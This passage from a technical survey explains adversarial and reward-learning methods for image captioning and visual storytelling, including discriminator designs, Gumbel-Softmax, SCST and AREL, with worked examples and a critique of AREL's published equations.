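A discriminator that scores captions one at a time cannot penalise a policy for repeatedly writing the same good sentence. Shetty and colleagues wanted variety, so their discriminator receives an image with a set of five captions and estimates the probability that humans wrote the set. The real sets come from MSCOCO, which has five human captions per image.

An LSTM first turns each caption $s_i$ into a vector $f(s_i)$. A learned set of weights $T_s$ converts this vector into a table $K_i$ with several columns, and for every column $l$ the discriminator computes

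$$c_l(s_i,s_j) = \exp\big(-\lVert K_{i,l} - K_{j,l}\rVert_1\big), \qquad d_l(s_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} c_l(s_i,s_j).$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two columns. Shetty and colleagues call the results distances, although they rise as captions become more alike; $c_l$ is 1 for two identical captions and close to 0 for two very different ones. Because the sum includes each caption's comparison with itself, every $d_l$ is 5 if the policy writes the same sentence five times and about 1 if the five sentences have nothing in common. Human captions of one picture usually fall between these values, since people name the same objects in different words. A set can therefore look artificial if it is too uniform or too varied.

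A second group of comparisons, with its own weights, measures how well each caption fits the photograph. The last layer combines the two groups into one probability, $D(S_p, x)$, for a set of captions $S_p$ and a photograph $x$. This probability can drop because the captions repeat each other or because they do not fit the photograph.

The policy's loss has three parts:

$$-\log D(S_p^g, x) + \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\text{dist}_s(S_p^g)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{dist}_s(S_p^r)]\big\rVert_2 + \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\text{dist}_x(S_p^g,x)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{dist}_x(S_p^r,x)]\big\rVert_2.$$

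The superscript $g$ marks generated sets and $r$ marks human ones. The first term falls when the discriminator rates the generated set as more human. The other two terms perform feature matching. They compare the average sentence-to-sentence and sentence-to-image measurements in a batch of generated sets with the averages for human sets, and they shrink as the averages get closer. Feature matching gives the policy many targets at once instead of only the discriminator's final probability.

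#### Passing a gradient through a word choice

Shetty and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax approximation instead of reinforcement learning. The approximation replaces a random word choice with a calculation that a gradient can pass through.

It starts from a method that draws each word with exactly its probability $\theta_i$. The method adds independent random noise $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each $\theta_i$ and picks the word with the highest total. Suppose the policy gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.2, and the noise values are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. The totals are −0.59, −0.20 and −1.91, so the method picks "puppy".

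Picking the highest total is still an abrupt choice, which blocks the gradient. The approximation replaces it with a softmax:

$$r'_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log\theta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j + \log\theta_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a definite choice. At $\tau = 0.5$, the value Shetty and colleagues used, the example gives 0.67 for "puppy", 0.31 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". At $\tau = 0.1$, "puppy" gets 0.98.

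The discriminator could distinguish such blends from human text, where each position holds exactly one word. Training failed for this reason when Shetty and colleagues gave it the policy's plain softmax probabilities, so they used the "straight-through" version instead. The discriminator receives the definite word "puppy", but the gradient is calculated as if it had received the blend. This makes the gradient only approximate, but the policy can learn how a change in each word would affect the score without needing extra completions.

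### Comparing every word with every part of the image

Dai and colleagues' evaluator reduces the image and the sentence to one vector each before comparing them. If the image vector does not record the colour of a hat, the evaluator cannot check the words "red hat". Dognin and colleagues built a discriminator that compares the image and sentence earlier, using a technique called co-attention.

Their discriminator divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 regions, and represents each region as a vector of 512 numbers. An LSTM produces a vector of the same size for each word. With the region vectors as the rows of a table $\mathbf{I}$ and the word vectors as the rows of a table $H$, the discriminator computes

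$$Y = \tanh\big(\mathbf{I}\,Q\,H^{\top}\big),$$

where $Q$ is a table of learned weights. $Y$ has one entry for every pair of region and word, so a ten-word caption has 1,960 entries. From $Y$ the discriminator works out how much weight each region should get given the caption, and how much each word should get given the image. It adds up the weighted regions into one vector $E_I$ and the weighted words into another, $E_S$. The score is $\sigma(E_I \cdot E_S)$, the same last step as in Dai and colleagues' design. The difference is that the image vector now depends on the caption. For "a man in a red hat", the discriminator can give most of the weight to the regions around the man's head.

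Dognin and colleagues also changed how the score reaches the policy. They used SCST, with the logarithm of the discriminator's score in place of CIDEr. With $w^s$ for the sampled caption and $\hat w$ for the greedy one, the policy's weights move in the direction

$$\big(\log D(I,w^s) - \log D(I,\hat w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s \mid I).$$

This method needs two captions per photograph, whereas Dai and colleagues' scheme needs more than two hundred for a long caption. But it gives up the word-by-word credit that the completions in their scheme supply. Dognin and colleagues argue that the greedy caption is a strong enough baseline to make up for this loss.

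The logarithm makes the update depend on the ratio of the two scores. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 has the same effect as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, which helps when the discriminator gives low scores to everything the policy writes. If the reward were the plain score, the first rise would have an eighth of the effect of the second.

Dognin and colleagues compared SCST with the Gumbel method, using the same discriminator design and four random starts for each. SCST worked better, even though it uses only the discriminator's output while the Gumbel method uses its gradient. The Gumbel versions often became unstable after 15 epochs (passes through the training data), and the SCST versions had smaller and steadier gradients. Feature matching, which Shetty and colleagues had found so useful, did not help here. The discriminator in this test scored single captions, so the result is weak evidence of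 how SCST would do with sets of five captions.

### One update with invented scores

SCST can combine the discriminator with a word-overlap metric. Dognin and colleagues did this by adding the CIDEr difference, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the difference in log scores:

$$A = \log\frac{D(I,w^s)}{D(I,\hat w)} + \lambda\big(\text{CIDEr}(w^s) - \text{CIDEr}(\hat w)\big).$$

They used $\lambda = 5$, and the following example shows how much that weight matters. For a photograph of a surfer, the greedy caption is "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" and the sampled caption is "a surfer leans into a small curling wave". The scores are invented, though about 0.5 is realistic for a machine caption. In runs that Dognin and colleagues describe as healthy, generated captions averaged roughly 0.5, human captions 0.75 and mismatched captions 0.1. CIDEr scores are divided by 100 here, so a published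 score of 100 becomes 1.0.

| | Greedy caption | Sampled caption | Contribution to $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator score | 0.50 | 0.70 | $\ln(0.70/0.50) = +0.34$ |
| CIDEr | 1.20 | 1.00 | $5 \times (-0.20) = -1.00$ |

Adding the CIDEr term to the discriminator reward lowers $A$ from +0.34 to −0.66, so training makes the sampled caption less probable instead of more probable.

To see the effect on one word, suppose the policy can follow the opening "a" with "man" (probability 0.6), "surfer" (0.3) or "person" (0.1). The calculation is the same as in the earlier SCST example, with $A$ as the reward difference and a step size of 1.

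| | Before | Discriminator only | Discriminator and CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| "surfer" | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| "person" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The discriminator alone moves the policy towards the more specific word, and the combined reward moves it back towards the common one. The two terms cancel when the CIDEr difference is $0.34/5$, or about 0.07, so a sampled caption that raises the discriminator's score from 0.5 to 0.7 loses its whole advantage if its CIDEr is seven points lower on the published scale. Single captions often differ by more than that. CIDEr therefore has a substantial effect on the combined reward, which fits the results of Dognin and colleagues, who got higher CIDEr scores and a smaller vocabulary with the combined reward than with the discriminator alone.

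### A weighted average, and a contest between captions

Chen and colleagues mixed the two signals as a weighted average. For a generated caption $\tilde x$ and human references $x$, their reward is

$$r = \lambda\, D(I,\tilde x) + (1-\lambda)\, Q(\tilde x, x),$$

where $Q$ is a metric such as CIDEr-D and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary metric training, which is why they describe earlier methods as a special case of theirs. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the surfing example gives $0.5 \times 0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0$, and the policy does not change at all. The same pair of captions can thus produce a push in either direction, or none, depending on how the designer weighs the two signals. No theory supplies the right value, and Chen and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as a setting to tune by experiment.

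They also tried two discriminators. One is an LSTM that receives the image as if it were the first word and then reads the caption. The other is a convolutional network that places the image and word vectors side by side and slides filters 1 to 16 positions wide across them, so narrow filters respond to short phrases and wide ones to most of the sentence. Both train on human, generated and mismatched captions, with the same half weights as Dognin and colleagues' loss.

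Li and colleagues objected to scoring a caption by itself. They argue that a yes-or-no discriminator easily becomes much stronger than the policy, and then gives nearly the same low score to every machine caption, good or bad. In their example, a photograph of a man in a suit and tie, a discriminator like Dai and colleagues' scored three captions at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.19, although one said only "a man wearing a suit and tie" and another also mentioned the glasses and the striped tie. Li and colleagues' own discriminator gave the same captions 0.45, 0.59 and 0.72. They picked the example themselves, but it illustrates the problem, because a policy can learn little from a difference of 0.04.

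Their discriminator makes captions compete. It computes the cosine similarity $s(c, I)$ between caption $c$ and image $I$, and divides the caption's share by the total for a whole set $\mathcal C$:

$$D(c \mid I, \mathcal C) = \frac{\exp(\gamma\, s(c,I))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal C}\exp(\gamma\, s(c',I))}, \qquad \gamma = 10.$$

The set contains the generated caption, a human caption for the same image, and the 63 captions of the other images in the training batch. If the human caption has a similarity of 0.8, the generated one 0.7, and each of the 63 others 0.1, the generated caption's score is 0.26. If the policy raises the generated caption's similarity to 0.8, its score rises to 0.49, because the multiplier $\gamma$ magnifies small differences in similarity.

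This arrangement needs no separate term for mismatched captions because they are already in the denominator. It also discourages vague captions. If the batch contains a second photograph of a man in a suit, that photograph's caption fits the first image fairly well and takes a share of the score, so a caption has to mention something particular to score well. For the policy, Li and colleagues kept Dai and colleagues' method of sampling sixteen completions per word.

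### What stable training required

The groups of Dai, Shetty, Dognin, Chen and Li each trained the policy on likelihood before the discriminator had any influence on it. They also pretrained the discriminator.

| | Policy, before adversarial training | Discriminator, before adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | likelihood, 20 epochs | 5 epochs |
| Shetty and colleagues | likelihood | correct against random image-caption pairs |
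| Dognin and colleagues | likelihood | 15 epochs in one version |
| Chen and colleagues | likelihood, 25 epochs | 10 epochs |
| Li and colleagues | likelihood, 20 epochs | 10 epochs |

Without the policy's first stage, Shetty and colleagues' generator got stuck writing random strings of words, and Li and colleagues' wrote nonsense captions. This happens because there are so many possible captions to search. An untrained policy picks almost evenly from a vocabulary of around 9,500 words, so its chance of writing any particular ten-word caption is about 1 in $10^{40}$. Everything it samples is gibberish, and the discriminator scores all of it near zero, so the differences between samples are too small to guide training.

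These systems therefore kept likelihood training, even though complaints about it had led researchers to adversarial training. The discriminator's reward adjusts a captioner that can already write passable sentences about pictures, and none of these researchers showed that it could teach an untrained policy to write them.

The discriminator and the policy also need to be balanced, because a weak discriminator gives misleading rewards and one that is far too strong gives uniform ones. Shetty and colleagues updated the discriminator five times for every policy update. They also checked its accuracy periodically and trained it further whenever it fell below 75%, so that the policy would not learn from a bad discriminator. That threshold is lower than it sounds, because a discriminator that always answers "fake" is right in 67% of cases if human, generated and mismatched sets are equally common.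 Li and colleagues also used five discriminator updates per policy update, while Dai and colleagues alternated one to one.

Shetty and colleagues' training was unstable without feature matching unless they mixed in further likelihood updates. It was also unstable when the Gumbel temperature was outside the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Within that range, the exact value made little difference.

Delbrouck, Vanderplaetse and Dupont (2019), in *Can adversarial training learn image captioning?*, tried to do without both likelihood training and reinforcement learning. Their policy passes its full list of word probabilities straight to the discriminator, so the gradient can flow back with no sampling in between. This is the approach that had failed for Shetty and colleagues, because the discriminator could recognise machine text by its blended words. Delbrouck and colleagues countered this with a gradient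 penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\rVert_2 - 1)^2\big], \qquad \hat x = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde x.$$

Here $\hat x$ is a random mixture of a human caption $x$ and a generated one $\tilde x$, and $\lambda$ is 9. The penalty grows when the discriminator's output changes too steeply or too gently between the two. This gives the policy a slope to follow even when the discriminator separates human and machine text perfectly. The policy also needed dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training. Without any dropout, the captions had a BLEU score of zero.

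The system wrote "a group of people standing in a kitchen" for a photograph of people standing around a kitchen, and it used "riding" and "standing" correctly. But its BLEU-4 score was only 7.3, while Rennie and colleagues' plain cross-entropy captioner had reached 28.6 on other MSCOCO images. Many captions consisted largely of the placeholder for unknown words. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that a single judgement on the whole sentence gave the system too little signal to learn some words.

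Other captions were fluent but unrelated to the image. For a picture of two people using laptops in a dark room, the system described a kitchen with a sink. The discriminator's loss had no term for mismatched captions, so the result is evidence for including one, but weak evidence, because the networks were small and the training set had only 50,000 images. Delbrouck and colleagues suggest that the model may not have taken the image into account, and recommend a stronger visual signal, a larger model and the full training set.

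## How adversarial reward learning works for visual stories

AREL, Wang and colleagues' method for visual storytelling, trains a policy alongside a reward network, as the adversarial captioning models do. Those models use discriminators that estimate the probability that a person wrote a text, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that a story's probability grows exponentially with its reward and derive different training rules for both networks from that assumption.

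### Five sentences written in parallel

The policy takes as input the features that ResNet-152, a pretrained convolutional network, extracts from the five photographs. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, then processes these features in both directions. It produces a context vector of 512 numbers for each photograph, half from each direction, so each vector also carries information about the other four photographs. A decoder turns each context vector into one sentence, using a vocabulary of the 9,837 words that occur more than three times in the training stories.

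The five decoders share the same weights and work in parallel, and the story is their sentences joined in order. No decoder receives the words that another decoder has written. With $h_i$ for the context vector of photograph $i$ and $W_i$ for its sentence, the policy's probability for a whole story $W$ is therefore a simple product:

$$\pi(W) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi(W_i \mid h_i).$$

This makes it hard to keep a story consistent. Suppose that for photographs of a graduation, the first decoder gives "my brother" and "my sister" a probability of 0.5 each, and the fifth gives "he" and "she" 0.5 each. Half of the sampled stories will then have a pronoun that doesn't match the sibling. The context vectors can carry shared information, such as the fact that the album shows a graduation, but not which word a decoder sampled. In one AREL story from Wang and colleagues' conference slides, "The family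 decided to go on a hike" comes just before "I had a great time."

### A reward for each sentence

The reward network also works on one sentence at a time. It represents each word as 128 numbers and slides filters across windows of two, three and four words. "My mom and dad attended", from the same slides, has four two-word windows, three three-word windows and two four-word windows. A pooling step condenses the filters' responses, and the network combines the result with features of the photograph. In slightly simplified notation, the reward for a sentence $S$ and a photograph with features $v$ is

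$$R(S, v) = a\cdot\big(f(S) + Mv\big) + c,$$

where $f(S)$ is the output of the filters and $a$, $M$ and $c$ are learned weights. A last function squeezes the result into a fixed range.

Wang and colleagues score each sentence separately because they found that five partial rewards guided the policy better than one overall score. These rewards are coarser than Dai and colleagues' estimates after every word, but they need no extra completions. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) similarly divides a language model's reasoning into slices of comparable length. It trains the model together with a discriminator that checks each slice, so that the feedback applies to a particular step.

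Because the reward network scores each sentence separately, it cannot lower the reward when one sentence repeats or contradicts another. Neither half of AREL therefore evaluates the wording of the story as a whole.

The formula also ranks sentences in the same order for every photograph, a consequence Wang and colleagues do not discuss. Multiplied out, it becomes $a\cdot f(S) + a\cdot Mv + c$, where the first term depends only on the sentence and the second only on the photograph. If "we went to the beach" scores higher than "we went to the party" for one photograph, it scores higher for every photograph, including one of a party. The last function squeezes the scores into a range but leaves their order unchanged.

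Wang and colleagues added the image features so that the reward would reflect relevance, but a network of this form cannot measure it. Their written description has the two sets of features placed side by side before a final layer, which gives the same result if that layer only takes a weighted sum. Another layer before the final one could have let the features interact, but the paper does not describe one. AREL also trains without the mismatched examples that most of the captioners used to make the discriminator use the picture.

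Relevance must then come mainly from the policy, which has already learned from matched photographs and stories. Human judges still found AREL's stories more relevant than those of the cross-entropy model. If the published formula is accurate, that gain was indirect, perhaps because the reward discouraged garbled or empty sentences that described no photograph well.

### From rewards to probabilities

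The derivation starts with a formula from energy-based models, a family of models that assign every possible example a number and convert the numbers to probabilities. For a story $W$ and a reward network with weights $\theta$,

$$p_\theta(W) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(W))}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_{W'} \exp(R_\theta(W')).$$

Wang and colleagues call this the reward Boltzmann distribution. The sum $Z_\theta$ runs over every possible text and makes the probabilities add up to one. A story with a reward of 0.6 is $e^{0.6-0.2} = 1.49$ times as probable as one with a reward of 0.2. The reward is ideal when $p_\theta$ equals the distribution of human stories.

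The method measures the distance between two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_W p(W)\log\frac{p(W)}{q(W)},$$

which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Three distributions take part: $p_\theta$, the policy $\pi_\beta$ with weights $\beta$, and the empirical distribution $p_e$, which gives every story in the training set the same probability and all other texts zero. The two networks play the game

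$$\max_\beta \min_\theta \; KL(p_e\,\|\,p_\theta) - KL(\pi_\beta\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The reward network is trained to move $p_\theta$ towards the human stories and away from the policy's stories, while the policy is trained to move towards $p_\theta$. A policy that matched $p_e$ perfectly would reproduce the training stories word for word, so the method depends on the networks generalising from them.

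To turn the game into a training rule, take the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula, $\log p_\theta(W) = R_\theta(W) - \log Z_\theta$, and substitute it into both divergences. With $H$ for entropy, the average of $-\log p$ under a distribution, this gives

$$KL(p_e\,\|\,p_\theta) = -H(p_e) - \mathbb{E}_{p_e}[R_\theta] + \log Z_\theta,$$

$$KL(\pi_\beta\,\|\,p_\theta) = -H(\pi_\beta) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R_\theta] + \log Z_\theta.$$

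When we subtract the second line from the first, $\log Z_\theta$ cancels:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{p_e}[R_\theta] + H(\pi_\beta) - H(p_e).$$

The cancellation makes the method practical. A vocabulary of 9,837 words allows about $8.5 \times 10^{39}$ ten-word sentences, so no computer could add up $Z_\theta$. The remaining terms in $J$ that depend on the weights can be estimated from samples of human and generated stories.

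The reward network's weights affect only the first two terms. Their gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(W)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_e}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(W)].$$

The reward network minimises $J$, so it moves in the opposite direction, which raises the rewards of human stories and lowers those of generated ones. The policy maximises the terms that contain $\pi_\beta$, and its gradient is

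$$\nabla_\beta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\big[(R_\theta(W) - \log \pi_\beta(W) - b)\,\nabla_\beta \log \pi_\beta(W)\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE update with an added term, $-\log\pi_\beta(W)$, which comes from the entropy and acts as a bonus for texts that have low probability under the policy. The bonus makes the policy less likely to produce the same story every time.

### Sign errors in the published equations

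The AREL paper prints the reward objective with the opposite sign, as the average reward of human stories minus the average reward of generated ones. Its algorithm then subtracts the gradient, so following these steps exactly would train the network to give human stories low rewards.

The policy's printed gradient adds $\log \pi$ where the derivation subtracts it, and the algorithm subtracts this gradient although the policy is supposed to maximise its objective.

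The printed gradients and both subtractions would be correct if $R$ stood for an energy, which is low for good texts. Energy-based models normally use this convention, with probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$. A plausible explanation is that Wang and colleagues switched from energies to rewards without updating every sign, though the paper does not mention such a change.

The mistake probably did not affect the trained system. Wang and colleagues plot the learned rewards, and human stories score higher on average than generated ones, as the derivation requires. In their comparison with GANs, the policy also minimises $-R$, which is the right sign for a reward. But that formula leaves out the entropy term. If training also left it out, the policy was not being trained to match the Boltzmann distribution, because for a fixed reward, the best policy without an entropy term always produces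 the highest-scoring text.

### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues present AREL as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for a reward that would explain examples of expert behaviour, here human stories, rather than learning a policy from a given reward.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward that scores all texts equally makes every story optimal, so it is consistent with any set of human stories and useless for training. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues trace to Brian Ziebart's work from 2008 and 2010, deals with this by assuming that experts choose each behaviour with a probability proportional to $\exp(R)$. Under this assumption, a constant reward predicts that people write random strings of words, which the training stories contradict.

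Under this assumption, finding the reward becomes a maximum likelihood problem. The best reward is the one that makes the human stories most probable, and improving it means moving $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_e}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(W)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(W)].$$

The first average can be computed from the training stories alone, but the second requires samples from $p_\theta$, which are as hard to draw as $Z_\theta$ is to compute. AREL uses the same rule but draws these samples from the policy.

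AREL's objective takes the KL divergence between human stories and the reward network's distribution, $KL(p_e\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which maximum likelihood would minimise, and subtracts a second KL divergence between the policy and $p_\theta$. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is never larger than $KL(p_e\,\|\,p_\theta)$, and the two are equal only when the policy matches $p_\theta$ exactly. The reward network therefore minimises an underestimate of its true error, and the policy makes that estimate more accurate by moving closer to $p_\theta$. If the policy is still far from $p_\theta$, the reward network can appear to improve without $p_\theta$ getting any closer to human stories.

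It also means that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning justifies AREL only if the policy can get close to $p_\theta$ and $p_\theta$ can get close to human writing. $p_\theta$ cannot get close to human writing with the rewards that Wang and colleagues used.

### How the linear reward differs from GAN losses

Wang and colleagues compare AREL with the two usual losses for a GAN's generator. The generator minimises either $-\log D$ or $\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a text is human-written, while AREL's policy maximises the score itself. Citing the paper that introduced the Wasserstein GAN, they write that the first loss tends to give unstable gradients and the second vanishing ones, and that AREL avoids both.

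This argument comes from image generation, where the gradient passes through the discriminator. In policy-gradient training for text, the policy receives only a number, and learning depends on how much that number differs between a better and a worse text. The table shows this difference for three pairs of scores.

| Scores of the two texts | Reward $\log D$ | Reward $-\log(1-D)$ | Reward $D$ (linear) |
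|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The linear reward never magnifies a small difference in scores. A few extreme scores therefore cannot dominate the updates, which reduces the risk of instability. But when every generated text scores near the bottom of the range, the signal is as weak as with $-\log(1-D)$. Li and colleagues criticized yes-or-no discriminators in captioning for the same problem.

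Yu and colleagues and Dai and colleagues had already used a linear reward for text, taking the discriminator's probability as the reward without applying a logarithm. AREL also differs from their work in how its reward network learns. A GAN discriminator is trained with a logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes and pushes its output towards a real probability. AREL's reward network is trained only to raise the average reward of human stories as far as possible above that of generated ones.

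That objective needs a limit, because if human stories score even slightly higher on average, the network could increase the difference without end by scaling up all its rewards. The Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator has an objective of the same form, limits how steeply the output can change with the input. AREL instead limits the output's range: some of Wang and colleagues' models used tanh, which keeps rewards between −1 and 1, and the others used another S-shaped function whose range is no wider.

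### What a bounded reward does to the theory

The limit conflicts with the assumption at the start of the derivation. The following calculation, which Wang and colleagues do not make, requires only the Boltzmann formula, the range of the reward and the vocabulary size.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the best sentence can be at most $e^{1-(-1)} = e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the worst. A fluent sentence about the photograph would have less than eight times the probability of ten random words. Since there are vastly more random strings than sensible sentences, the random strings would together have most of the total probability.

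Suppose that $10^{20}$ of the $8.5 \times 10^{39}$ possible ten-word sentences are sensible, which is a generous guess. Give each of these the maximum reward and every other string the minimum. The total probability of all the sensible sentences is then about

$$\frac{10^{20} \times 7.4}{8.5 \times 10^{39}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-20}.$$

A policy that matched this distribution perfectly would write a sensible sentence about once in $10^{19}$ attempts.

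Adding the rewards of all five sentences does not solve the problem. The best story can then be up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the worst. But the number of possible stories is also the number of possible sentences raised to the fifth power, so each of the five sentences still has the same tiny chance of making sense.

For sensible sentences to get half of the total probability, their rewards would have to be about 46 points higher than those of nonsensical sentences, but the available range is only 2 points.

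With co-training, the reward network can learn to recognise random words once the policy starts generating them, but it has too little influence on the objective for this to help. The average rewards of human and generated texts can never differ by more than 2, so even a perfect reward network can penalise the policy by at most 2 points. The entropy of completely random ten-word sentences is about 92, while a policy that generates only the $10^{20}$ sensible ones can reach at most 46. Under the full objective, generating random words therefore loses at most 2 points in reward and gains about 46 in entropy.

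The entropy bonus shows the same imbalance in single updates. For a ten-word sentence, $-\log\pi$ is 12 if the policy gives each word a probability of 0.3, and 16 if it gives each word 0.2. This increase of 4 is twice the full range of the reward, so the policy would learn to prefer less likely wording almost regardless of what the reward network had learned.

A small weight on the entropy term could correct this. In this example, a weight of about 0.04 would widen the effective range from 2 to the necessary 46. The AREL paper's derivation does not include such a weight.

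The limit also changes what the reward network learns. For a fixed policy, the ideal reward is 1 for every text that people write more often than the policy does, and −1 for every text that the policy writes more often. This reward doesn't measure how good a text is. A real network gives graded scores because it generalises from limited data. Texts that neither people nor the policy write do not appear in training, so their rewards are whatever the network happens to assign.

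Something other than the stated optimum kept AREL from writing random words, most likely the policy's starting point. Wang and colleagues first trained the policy with cross-entropy for about 5 to 10 hours and kept the best version. During this stage, they used scheduled sampling, which reduces exposure bias by sometimes giving the decoder its own last word instead of the human one. They then began AREL, switching between training the policy and the reward network every 50 or 100 updates. The instructions for their released code follow the same order.

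A policy that begins this way almost never samples a random string, so its updates mostly compare one readable story with another. The reward then serves to choose among texts that cross-entropy training already makes likely. Leaving out the entropy term, as the formula in the GAN comparison does, would also remove the pressure towards random words. AREL's best versions score within 1.6 points of the starting model on every automatic metric, which is consistent with a small adjustment to that model.

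AREL's reward could still have been useful despite this calculation. A reward between −1 and 1 can rank two readable stories, and a policy gradient needs nothing more. But the ranking needs separate evidence, such as human judgements, because the proof that the policy's optimum is human-like writing does not apply to the system that Wang and colleagues built.

### Other adversarial storytellers

Before AREL, Zhiqian Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) described a system of the same kind in *Multimodal Storytelling via Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It used a GAN to learn how to build storylines of events from more than one type of data. In imitation learning, a system learns from examples of the desired behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. They treated a storyline as a summary that helps people cope with too much information.

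Zhiqian Chen and colleagues learned from examples for a reason close to that of Wang and colleagues. Chen's group observed that no widely accepted measure of a good storyline existed, and that earlier methods relied on assumptions about what users wanted, which might be wrong. They report that their method picked up users' unstated intentions and clearly beat its competitors in a user study. However, AREL's creators describe the method's output as a stream of entities, very different from the descriptions a person would write, so its success is little evidence that the approach would work for generating prose.

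*Show, Reward and Tell* (Jing Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same task as AREL with a similar generator. One recurrent network reads the photographs in order, and a second generates a sentence from each of the first network's states. But the first network runs only forward, so the sentence for the second photograph cannot depend on the third.

The reward comes from two discriminators, one for relevance and one for style. Each sorts its input into three classes instead of two:

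| Discriminator | Input | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | one photograph and one sentence | matching human sentence, human sentence from elsewhere, generated sentence |
| Style | a whole story | human story, human sentences combined at random, generated story |

For sentence $y_n$ in story $y$, with photograph $x_n$, the reward is

$$R(y_n) = \lambda\, C^m(\text{paired} \mid x_n, y_n) + (1-\lambda)\, C^s(\text{human} \mid y),$$

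where $C^m$ and $C^s$ are the two discriminators' probabilities for the best class. All sentences in a story share the same style score. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and a style score of 0.3, a sentence with a relevance score of 0.6 gets $0.42 + 0.09 = 0.51$, and one with 0.2 gets $0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23$. The relevance discriminator alone decides which sentences within a story get more credit.

This design avoids both weaknesses of AREL's reward network. The relevance discriminator trains on mismatched sentences, and it multiplies the image and sentence features instead of adding them. For example, if the image feature and the sentence feature are each +1 for a beach and −1 for no beach, their product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. With addition, a sentence that mentions a beach scores 2 points more than one that does not, whatever the image shows.

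The style discriminator, unlike AREL's reward network, receives all five sentences together. The random combinations train it to distinguish a coherent story from five good human sentences that don't belong together. However, it represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, so it cannot check grammar or word order within a sentence. For example, "The dog chased the boy" and "the boy chased the dog" have the same average. The relevance discriminator can partly compensate because it processes words in order.

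Jing Wang and colleagues also started from cross-entropy training with scheduled sampling, and they cut the learning rate to a tenth when the adversarial stage began. Their policy gradient uses one sampled story at a time and a baseline equal to the policy's expected reward. It has no entropy term, and they don't claim that the policy converges to a particular distribution.

They tested each discriminator separately on the VIST validation stories. These scores cannot be compared directly with AREL's because the evaluation setups differ.

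| Discriminators used | METEOR | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.03 | 9.79 | 4.49 |
| Style only | 11.15 | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Relevance only | 12.19 | 10.99 | 4.98 |
| Both | 12.32 | 11.35 | 5.16 |

The relevance discriminator accounts for most of the improvement in METEOR. The style discriminator adds little to METEOR but more to CIDEr, and it may help readers more than these scores indicate, because word-overlap metrics hardly measure whether sentences belong together. Jing Wang and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the highest scores with $\lambda$ around 0.7, which gives relevance more than twice the weight of style. They chose that weight using metrics based on word overlap, so people might prefer a different one.

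The discriminators also helped on stories assembled from travel blogs. METEOR rose from 7.82 to 9.90 for posts about Disneyland and from 7.39 to 8.39 for posts about New York. In a user study, 30 volunteers rated the system's stories higher for relevance and style than those of three older systems. The study did not include the same generator without discriminators, so the higher ratings may come from the better generator as much as from the learned reward.

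The same group later extended the design in *Show, Reward, and Tell* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which kept the hierarchical generator and adversarial training and built attributes into the generator.

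## What automatic scores and word statistics show

The first adversarial captioners scored lower on word-overlap metrics than models trained with cross-entropy alone. Dai and colleagues scored captions from people, from a cross-entropy model, and from the same generator after adversarial training. For the human rows, they picked one caption per image at random and compared it with the other human captions for that image. In this table and the later ones, BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE scores are multiplied by 100.

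| Dataset | Captions from | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | People | 19.2 | 24.0 | 84.9 | 21.1 |
| MSCOCO | Cross-entropy | 29.9 | 24.8 | 102.0 | 19.9 |
| MSCOCO | Adversarial | 20.7 | 22.4 | 79.5 | 18.2 |
| Flickr30k | People | 18.5 | 19.4 | 62.7 | 15.9 |
| Flickr30k | Cross-entropy | 30.5 | 21.5 | 76.7 | 16.8 |
| Flickr30k | Adversarial | 8.8 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 8.7 |

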